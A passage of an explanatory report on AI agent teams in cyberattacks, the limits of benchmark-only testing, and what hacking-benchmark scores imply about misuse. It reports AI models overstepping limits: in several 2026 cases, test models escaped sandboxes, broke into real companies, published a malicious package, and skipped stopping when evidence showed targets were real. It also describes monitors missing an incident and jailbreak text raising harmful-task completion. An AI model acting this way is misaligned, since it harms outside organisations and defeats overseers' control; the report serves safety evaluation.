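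The equal budgets make the comparison fair but limit what it implies about misuse. Attempts averaged about 4,800 tokens of reasoning, roughly 3,600 words, which a team had to share among its agents. An attacker with more computing power may not care that a team uses it inefficiently. The software-repair and command-line results are uncertain because each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

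Teams seem most useful when a task divides into independent parts, when something can check and combine the results, and when a single agent often fails. Scanning many machines or testing a website for several types of flaw has this structure. Moving from one compromised machine to the next is more like the Minecraft task, because each step changes what is possible afterwards. The successful hacking systems fit this pattern. Zhu and colleagues assigned different types of flaw to different specialists, while Singer and colleagues had one planner control the overall sequence and delegate limited jobs.

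A campaign against many organisations is even easier to divide among agents, since one intrusion rarely depends on another. Kim and colleagues measured success on individual tasks, so their results are not evidence against gains from attacking many targets at once. Even if teams are no better than single agents at breaking into one company, an attacker could still reach far more companies by running many agents.

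### One operator with 12 agents

In November 2026 the security company Acronis described an operation much like the supervision example. According to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, one operator used 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Some of the agents were idle (Lagonsin, 2026, *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*). The rest scanned for weaknesses, attacked, wrote reports or maintained the operator's servers, partly using open-source penetration-testing platforms.

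*Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents obtained data or access at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. They had hundreds of targets, so their success rate was at most a few per cent. The harm was still serious. The stolen data included emergency dispatch records from seven Taipei districts, with street-level locations. In Thailand, the agents selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities.

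The evidence is unusually direct because the investigators found the operator's own server. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history and victims' data, which showed what the operator had requested and what the agents had done. The investigators infer with high confidence that the attacker was a single person based in Hualien City, Taiwan. They are less sure of the motive, which they presume was money. The extent of the theft is also not entirely clear. Acronis's summary refers to stolen medical data, but as The Hacker News points out, the detailed account of a Taipei patient platform describes the records only as exposed.

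The agents did not communicate with each other, although Acronis describes them as working together. They worked on different tasks in parallel, and the operator coordinated them by copying one agent's output and pasting it into another. The agents also produced more material than one person could easily handle, and many errors. At Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, for example, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist.

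The operator tried to save time by telling the agents not to bother him. This reduced supervision but also led to poorer judgement, and the agents skipped a Honduran military base because they considered it out of scope. The agents were also fairly weak. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to attack, so the operator switched to locally run models with their safety training removed, which Acronis found less effective. Better local models without safety training would probably have increased both the success rate and the number of agents one person could manage.

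A second exposed server suggests this was not an isolated case. In October 2026 the security company VULONE reported that a single operator linked to China had run 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days, mostly against government and industry in Asia. The operator reached 48 systems, according to VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

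Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a campaign in which speed mattered more than the number of organisations. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of the year. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a multi-agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions. The agents took thousands of third-party credentials, and the campaign lasted less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

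SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the framework scanned for credentials, fixed its own faults and changed network addresses without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the campaign, so the account of how it worked comes from an investigation of the breach itself. Its investigators only suspect that the attacker's motive was financial. It is also uncertain how much of the speed came from having several agents. Criminals have long used ordinary scripts to collect credentials in bulk, and scripts can run in parallel too. But a script often stops at an unexpected error until someone repairs it. The agents may have helped mainly by removing that delay.

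The attacker still broke in and set up the framework before the agents took over. Google had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that tried unsuccessfully to build an automated hacking framework with Google's Gemini. The attacker's framework relied on a coding chatbot and written instructions, so tighter control over specialised hacking agents might not have prevented the campaign.

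### AI swarms in influence operations

In a coordinated influence operation, an organisation controls many accounts that pretend to be independent people. In an AI swarm, agents would run the accounts and adapt their messages to each other and to the public's replies. Multiple agents seem well suited to this work because they can post in parallel, each can keep a separate memory of its account's invented life and past conversations, and one person could supervise many more accounts than they could write for.

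Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, anticipates coordinated swarm attacks and the rapid spread of disinformation through networks of agents. Dividing an operation among many agents could also make it harder to detect, because each agent might look innocent on its own. These are forecasts, as the paper classifies possible threats and proposes research on them but does not demonstrate a swarm that changed people's opinions.

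The hacking cases support the forecast only indirectly. They show that one person can direct several agents at many targets, and that agents can work for hours with little help. They do not show whether agents can pass as a community of real people for months, or whether coordinated accounts persuade better than the same number of accounts acting separately.

Influence is also much harder to measure than hacking, where a flag or a stolen password proves that an intrusion worked. Counting posts does not show whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers can test a swarm on simulated users without deceiving anyone, but they would then have to show that real people respond the same way. The supervision formula can estimate how many accounts one person could run, but not how many people those accounts would persuade, and there is no good basis yet for choosing a success rate like the 2% in the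 hacking example.

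## What benchmark-only evaluation prevents, and where containment has failed

In benchmark-only evaluation, researchers never try a method on outside systems or people. For example, they might test an influence campaign only on simulated users. This prevents the experiment itself from causing harm as long as the barriers around the test hold. In 2026, four leading AI companies disclosed or confirmed cases in which such barriers had failed.

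### How researchers describe the practice

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer stay safe over long tasks. Its 570 cases cover jobs such as booking tickets and reorganising files. In some cases an honest user gives unclear instructions, and in others the user has malicious aims. Each case has its own mock tools, short functions that look like real software to the agent but only return prepared text. If the agent looks up the office's payment cards, it receives invented ones, and if it books a row of seats, no theatre receives the order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use parts of the benchmark to probe deployed agents. To reduce this risk, they left out real credentials, private data and working attack payloads.

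In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present CITA, a general method for deciding which tool an agent should call next. They say they tested it in "benchmarked tool environments rather than real-world high-stakes deployments", and that anyone who deploys it still needs tool permissions, sandboxing, rate limits, logs and human confirmation of irreversible actions. These measures, like the approval prompts in many scaffolds, guard against mistakes but not misuse.

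Statements like these describe the experiment more than the release. Chen and colleagues published their cases, mock tools and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and alter them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors what safeguards they have for releasing risky material, and Chen and colleagues cited the mock tools and the absence of credentials and payloads. Leaving out payloads limits what a reader obtains, but anyone with the code can connect live tools in place of the mock ones.

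### Four kinds of target

"Benchmark-only" tests can have very different barriers between the agent and real systems. Mock tools are the strongest barrier because there is no real system behind them. Chen and colleagues' templates don't allow test cases to mention that the environment is simulated, so an agent may act as though the bookings were real, but this doesn't affect anyone's safety. Mock tools are less realistic, however, and Chen and colleagues note that their benchmark misses some of the risks of live services and real user accounts.

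Isolated machines, such as those hosting the XBOW websites and the GOAD network, run real software behind a barrier. An attack on them really succeeds or fails, but its effects stay inside the test. Because the software is real, an agent may find a previously unknown flaw in the target or in the sandbox that confines the agent.

Some benchmarks use retired vulnerabilities, flaws that are already public and that the software's maintainers have usually fixed. Zhu and colleagues' 14 web flaws were of this kind. ExploitGym, a newer example run by academics from four institutions, tests whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working exploit (Willison, 2026). Such tests still need an isolated machine, because using old flaws does not control where the test runs. Retired flaws can also still do harm, since many organisations are slow to install fixes.

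A consenting live target is a working system whose owner has agreed to an attack, as in penetration testing. This is the most realistic option and the hardest to contain. The owner can accept risks to their own machines, but not on behalf of the customers whose data they hold or the companies whose services they use.

| Target | Damage to third parties | Exposure of private data | Discovery of live flaws |
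|---|---|---|---|
| Mock tools | Blocked | Blocked if all records are invented | Blocked |
| Isolated machines | Blocked while the isolation holds | Blocked if the machines hold no real data | Possible |
| Retired vulnerabilities | Depends on where the test runs | Depends on where the test runs | Less likely, but known flaws still work on unpatched systems |
| Consenting live targets | Possible through shared services | Possible | Likely, and often the purpose |

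### One method from testing to reuse

Suppose a university team develops a tool-use method similar to CITA. Before each step, the agent proposes three possible tool calls. A separate scoring model estimates how likely each one is to lead to success in the end, and the agent makes the call with the highest score. Li and colleagues define the quantity that the scoring model estimates as

V*(s, a) = Pr(y = 1 | s, a)

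Here s is what the agent has seen so far, a is a possible tool call, and y is 1 if the whole task succeeds. CITA multiplies its estimate of V* by its confidence in that estimate. In one example, a student asks the agent to finish an online quiz. Starting a quiz attempt scores 0.74 × 0.82 = 0.61, while listing the questions scores 0.28 × 0.71 = 0.20, because the questions are unavailable until an attempt has begun. An agent without the scoring model tried to list the questions first and failed.

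The team tests its method with mock tools and invented records, so its agent may delete the wrong file or pay the wrong person, but only inside the program. This protection matters a lot. When Chen and colleagues ran 13 models on their benchmark, the agents stayed safe from start to finish in an average of 29% of cases with honest users and 32% with malicious ones. In the rest, they took at least one step that broke the safety criteria, though some of those steps were only wasteful. With live accounts, thousands of runs like these could have changed real bookings, files and payments.

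Simulation doesn't have to make the method worse, either. CITA learns partly from a simulator that assigns invented success rates to tools and never calls a real service. When Li and colleagues removed the simulated training data, average task success fell from 49.7% to 38.6%, the largest drop in their ablations.

The team then publishes its paper, code and trained scoring model. Because it used mock tools, the published logs can't contain a stranger's data or reveal an unknown flaw in real software. If it had used isolated machines with real software, it would have needed to search the logs for new flaws and warn the maintainers before release. But testing on a benchmark doesn't limit what the team publishes.

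Finally, a stranger downloads the method and uses it against a target of their own choosing. The restriction blocks nothing at this stage. The method can still apply because y in the formula can represent either a finished quiz or a successful break-in, and an intrusion also depends on taking steps in the right order. However, a scoring model trained on office tools transfers poorly to hacking tools, so the stranger would need new training records, which take time and skill to produce.

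How much work it takes to reuse a team's research depends on what the team released. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *AgentRobustBench*. They took the public training code for an earlier tool-use method and, without changing it, replaced its 4,000 training examples with versions containing typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. The resulting agent coped better with unreliable tools. They also released their own code, data and trained models. Someone with harmful training data could make the same kind of substitution, however the original researchers ran their tests.

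### The case for the norm

The strongest reason to test only on benchmarks is that it prevents harm that researchers' own experiments would otherwise cause. It is also cheap, as Chen and colleagues spent about 5,000 yuan (roughly $700) on model fees and used about 672 hours of computing on graphics processors for their local experiments. A rule about how researchers test is also easier to enforce than one about what others might do with the results. A reviewer can read a mock tool's code and see that it only returns text, but judging whether a method will help criminals in two years is far harder.

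Prepared tasks also make experiments easier to repeat, because a live website may change or disappear before anyone can check a result. This advantage is limited for Chen and colleagues' experiments, because they have since revised some of their cases and they reached several commercial models through intermediaries, without being able to verify the exact model versions.

The main drawback of benchmark-only evaluation is its limited realism. A developer that wants to know whether its model could attack a real company learns less from testing it on a simplified one. Developers therefore face pressure to make tests more lifelike, to remove the safeguards that would make a model refuse, and sometimes to allow internet access. Each of these changes makes the result more informative but also makes a containment failure more dangerous.

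### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in three of the 141,006 runs it searched, a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

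These cases undermine the claim that a benchmark test cannot hurt outsiders. They were not misuse, since nobody directed the models at the organisations they attacked.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

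In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and, in four runs, attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

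Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter the company's database. An internal research model, also unable to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

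By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had not noticed either, partly because it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests after they ended. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

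In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. It was cautiously optimistic because the most recent model had stopped by itself. In September, however, after further experiments, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (a tendency to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm).

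Anthropic's experiments support the revision. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same tool outputs without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to interpret the outputs as coming from a real system. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

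Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they wrote. The same caution applies to other evaluations, since researchers often read a model's reasoning to find out why it did something. Anthropic also maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models' behaviour still contributed, because they caused harm with the access that the misconfiguration gave them.

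These conclusions come mainly from Anthropic, whose models caused the damage, although it published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The revised account is also less flattering to Anthropic than the first.

### When the model breaks the seal

OpenAI's models created their own connection out of the sandbox, whereas Anthropic's used one that should not have been open. OpenAI's models were attempting ExploitGym with their safeguards deliberately reduced, and according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the solution. Although ExploitGym uses retired vulnerabilities, the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for storing software packages, used it to leave the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face.

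There were warnings before the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had used the same service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May. In early July, agents compromised the service and caused an outage. OpenAI had regarded the evaluation environment as secure.

Hugging Face reported that the models had also used a third company's infrastructure as a launching point for the breach. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes that company, Modal, as saying that its platform was not compromised and that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet.

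Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in a separate test, another model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. Even a well-designed test can fail this way if researchers do not clear the environment between runs.

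Containment may also fail in tests with no hacking objective. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in May, OpenAI agents misused RubyGems, a public host for Ruby software. OpenAI said the agents were not supposed to have web access, so they used the service as a makeshift browser to collect public web data. The agents also tried at least six times to exploit an unknown flaw that could have exposed other users' credentials. The RubyGems team found no evidence that anyone had succeeded, but the researchers who uncovered the campaign could not rule it out.

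Meta and Google have confirmed similar failures. One of Meta's models entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express covered Google's case in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Four developers have been affected, so one careless contractor does not sufficiently explain the failures.

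The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The test relied on the model to stay within its permitted scope, so no barrier failed in this case.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then added a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk security tests to stronger sandboxes.

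Anthropic also looked for causes in training. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model would break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems to succeed at a task, while the same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its normal training contributed to the incidents, but it did not find a single root cause.

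Newer models did better but were still unreliable. In a simulated copy of the failed exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These models always wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated before they did harm, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

Containing the strongest models now takes more resources than containment does for a university team using mock tools. OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the controls the company had begun to add by August, including stronger sandboxes and networks designed so that one compromised component would not open a path outside. New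 monitors also inspect the models' internal activity and actions, which OpenAI estimated adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity they cover.

At that stage, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false before they had to pause the run. Together, these steps could take an hour, which is longer than any of Incalmo's successful attacks on simulated networks took.

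In October, OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the change to the series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline replacement, which the company had its strongest models attack. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Finding such weaknesses in a planned exercise is better than finding them after a breach, but the results show how hard it is to build a secure environment for these models.

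The company later shortened its response time. Its monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and a separate control can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so the control helps only if someone or something recognises the problem quickly.

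### What to verify before calling a test contained

A test is contained if the agent cannot affect anything outside it. If the agent has only mock tools, a researcher can establish this by checking the code to confirm that no tool runs arbitrary commands or opens a network connection. A single general-purpose tool can break containment even if the others are mocked. For example, a mock payment service does little to contain an agent that also has a working command line and an open network connection.

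If an agent can run code, its containment has to be tested. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to block every connection except the one to the model, and to verify this before each evaluation. The safest check is to try to connect from inside the environment. Written instructions and shared assumptions are poor evidence, since Anthropic had stated in its prompts that there was no internet access when there was.

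The sandbox also has to contain the particular model being tested, since one that held an older model may not hold a newer one. Anthropic asks evaluators to first have that model try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Teams also need to clear leftover files and credentials between runs.

Faulty tasks are a safety problem in a hacking test, whereas in a software-repair benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified they mainly distort the scores. An agent that cannot reach its hacking target may look for another one, as two of Anthropic's models did, so evaluators should confirm that each task has a solution and that the target is online. Anthropic also recommends that prompts list the permitted targets and state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions of the environment. A model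 that finds that a description is false may start to doubt whether anything in its environment is real.

Monitoring has to cover what the agent does on the network as well as what it writes. When Anthropic applied its new reasoning-based monitors to the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor, like the model itself, to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Monitors also need to be able to stop a run, because reading a log a month later is too late to prevent harm.

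How much a team should report about containment depends on the model and its tools. Li and colleagues tested models with seven and eight billion parameters on ordinary tool-use tasks. For such work, a few sentences would be enough to report what the agent could run, whether it had a network connection and how the team checked. A developer that removes a frontier model's safeguards and instructs it to hack should report much more. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company eventually aims to produce full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI models will be difficult.

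## What a benchmark score says about misuse

Even when containment holds, a benchmark score is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with an agent. Researchers obtain the score with a particular model, scaffold and number of attempts, and an attacker can change all of these, so a low score can understate the danger. Most benchmark targets are also easier to attack than a well-run company network, which means a high score can overstate it. Nearly all the measurements again come from computer security.

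### What $36 of computing bought in 2025

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with little money and no outside help. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight coding model, in an existing hacking scaffold and tested it on three capture-the-flag benchmarks. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 challenges from a university's annual contest, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions.

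The main comparison used 36 InterCode tasks and a budget of eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, which cost less than $36. At the start, the agent solved an average of 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised that rate to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of change, none of which used hints from a person or a stronger model.

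| Change | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts at each task | Higher success on all three benchmarks, with smaller gains from each extra attempt | Up to 33 attempts within the budget |
| More steps in each attempt | Higher success, levelling off at 40 steps | 2.5 hours at that point |
| Model revises the task prompt after each failure | Largest gain, and better than plain repetition | Up to 15 attempts within the budget |
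| Training the model on its own successes | Higher success on new tasks after training on 33 successful runs | 7.1 hours |
| Model redesigns the scaffold's workflow | Better workflows, but erratic results along the way | About 2.1 hours per redesign, plus 1.3 for a final test |

Revising the prompt probably worked best because each attempt could use what the last one had revealed, whereas a plain repeat starts without that information. Longer attempts helped less because the agent often got stuck issuing the same command. A model trained for twice as long on the same 33 runs produced less varied attempts, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

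The 40% figure compares one attempt with many, so some of the gain comes from trying again. A real attacker can often try again too, so this doesn't make the figure misleading, but the underlying model did not become 40% more skilled. The test was also small, with each task worth almost three percentage points.

The scores are now out of date, but the problem they exposed remains. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including some by leading AI companies. One measured success over up to 30 attempts, but none tested the last three changes in the table. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

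The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits each of its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI acknowledges that results obtained with this cap and a simple scaffold understate what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and without the cap it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

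Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, ranked models by how far each got on its own through an attack on a defended network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the ranking disappeared once the firm added an inexpensive scaffold. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

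Scores on benchmarks that measure whether an agent refuses harmful tasks are also unstable. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite a test in which GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when asked directly, and 73% when the request included a standard text for defeating refusals. They also ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement about which models were safest, with a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks cover different risks, but a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another.

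### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

Researchers don't know p, so they run each task several times and estimate the result from the record. If c of n runs succeeded, then

pass@k = average over all tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

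C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the k runs include at least one success. Wei and colleagues usually ran each task 12 times. If three of the 12 runs succeed, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 36/66, or 45%.

The effect of repeated attempts has to be calculated task by task. An average score of 10% could mean that the agent has a 10% chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts at each would solve about 65% of them. It could also mean that the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, in which case ten attempts would still solve only 10%. If a paper publishes only the average, readers can't tell which is true.

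The gap between average and eventual success can be large even for recent models. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten long hacking scenarios. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives an average success rate of 59%, but the model solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

Repeating a task helps an attacker only if they can tell which attempt worked. This is often easy in hacking, because a successful attempt gives the attacker access or hidden data. Other tasks give less feedback. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of ten leading agents on general tasks in which extra attempts did not reliably improve performance, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had succeeded. The pass@k calculation is therefore more informative about break-ins than about influence campaigns or biological design, where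 an attacker may wait months to learn whether anything worked.

### Targets that remember failed attempts

Wei and colleagues distinguish non-stateful environments, which an attacker can reset, from stateful ones, which change after each attempt. For example, an attacker can restore a program copied to their own computer and try again as often as they like, but they can't reset a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords.

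Most benchmarks can be reset between attempts, and pass@k relies on this. If a target retains the effects of earlier attempts, later attempts are no longer independent, and the attacker may run out of them. For example, if an account locks after three failures, an attacker with a 10% chance per attempt has a 27% chance of getting in, even if they had planned more attempts.

Defenders can have a similar effect without a fixed limit. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a probability q that someone notices and shuts the attacker out. The chance of eventual success, even with unlimited attempts, is then

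p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of ending the attack. An attacker with no limit on attempts would then succeed 36% of the time. With ten attempts the figure is 34%, compared with 65% under pass@k, which assumes the attacker can keep trying after every failure.

An attacker facing such a target has to do more of the work beforehand, for example by training the model or improving its scaffold on similar systems. These changes needed the most compute in the 2025 experiment, where training alone used almost the whole budget. Wei and colleagues conclude that an attacker with little computing power is mainly a threat to resettable targets, and that evaluators should assess the two kinds of target separately. This conclusion is less reassuring about well-funded attackers, who can afford the preparation.

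It also applies to one target at a time. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into can start afresh with each new one, much like the operator with 12 agents and hundreds of targets. The fresh start is only partial because organisations share warnings and often use the same security products.

### Why a high score can overstate the danger

The most important difference between a test and a real attack is usually that the test has no defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, notes that its test networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alert.

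In Irregular's short challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. On challenges about evading detection, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The set had only 22 challenges across all three areas, so the evasion figure is rough, but the results suggest that skill at breaking in has improved faster than skill at staying hidden.

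Test designers also often plant a weakness or reuse a known one, which guarantees that a solution exists. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark removes this guarantee by using current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), but none in the hardest category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges. These tasks differ from the short challenges in other ways, so planted flaws do not explain the whole difference in scores.

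Even so, 38% on real software is a serious result. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a modern mobile device. It also found one in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, and a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

A flag also helps the agent by showing conclusively whether the attack worked. Real intrusions have clear signals like this too, but an attacker must also judge whether the stolen data is valuable or current, or whether a reported weakness exists.

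Finally, a model may have seen the task before. Albayaydh and colleagues review evidence that leaked solutions and weak tests have inflated scores on agent benchmarks. Capture-the-flag challenges are especially prone to leaks because competitors often publish their solutions. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, prior exposure is a bigger problem for the 58% starting score than for the improvement, since the same model produced both. It could still affect the improvement if extra attempts gave the model more chances to recall a published solution.

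### Attacks on whole test networks

AISI's test networks, which it calls cyber ranges, address several of these problems. An agent has to carry out a long attack across many machines, with a budget large enough to recover from mistakes. Over 2026 the institute made the targets harder as models got better at attacking them.

| Published in 2026 | Test network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
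| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. One version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10, but with so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per run, so these scores understate what the model could achieve with more tokens.

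By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could almost complete the whole attack on the weak network, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a stronger network, so its result on the weak network was a poor predictor of its performance there.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no route that its designers deliberately left open. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses,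 ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

This result weakens two of the usual reasons for discounting a high score, because the models could not have relied on a planted flaw and are unlikely to have memorized the solution to a newly built network. Repeated attempts also matter less, because an agent that succeeds almost every time needs only one try, while an agent with a 10% chance of success needs many, which a real target may not allow. Twelve successes in a row are hard to explain by luck, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would manage them only about 7% of the time.

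Other reasons for caution remain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Repeating the test does not remove that head start if every run has the same error. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the model can do without them, but not what a member of the public could get it to do.

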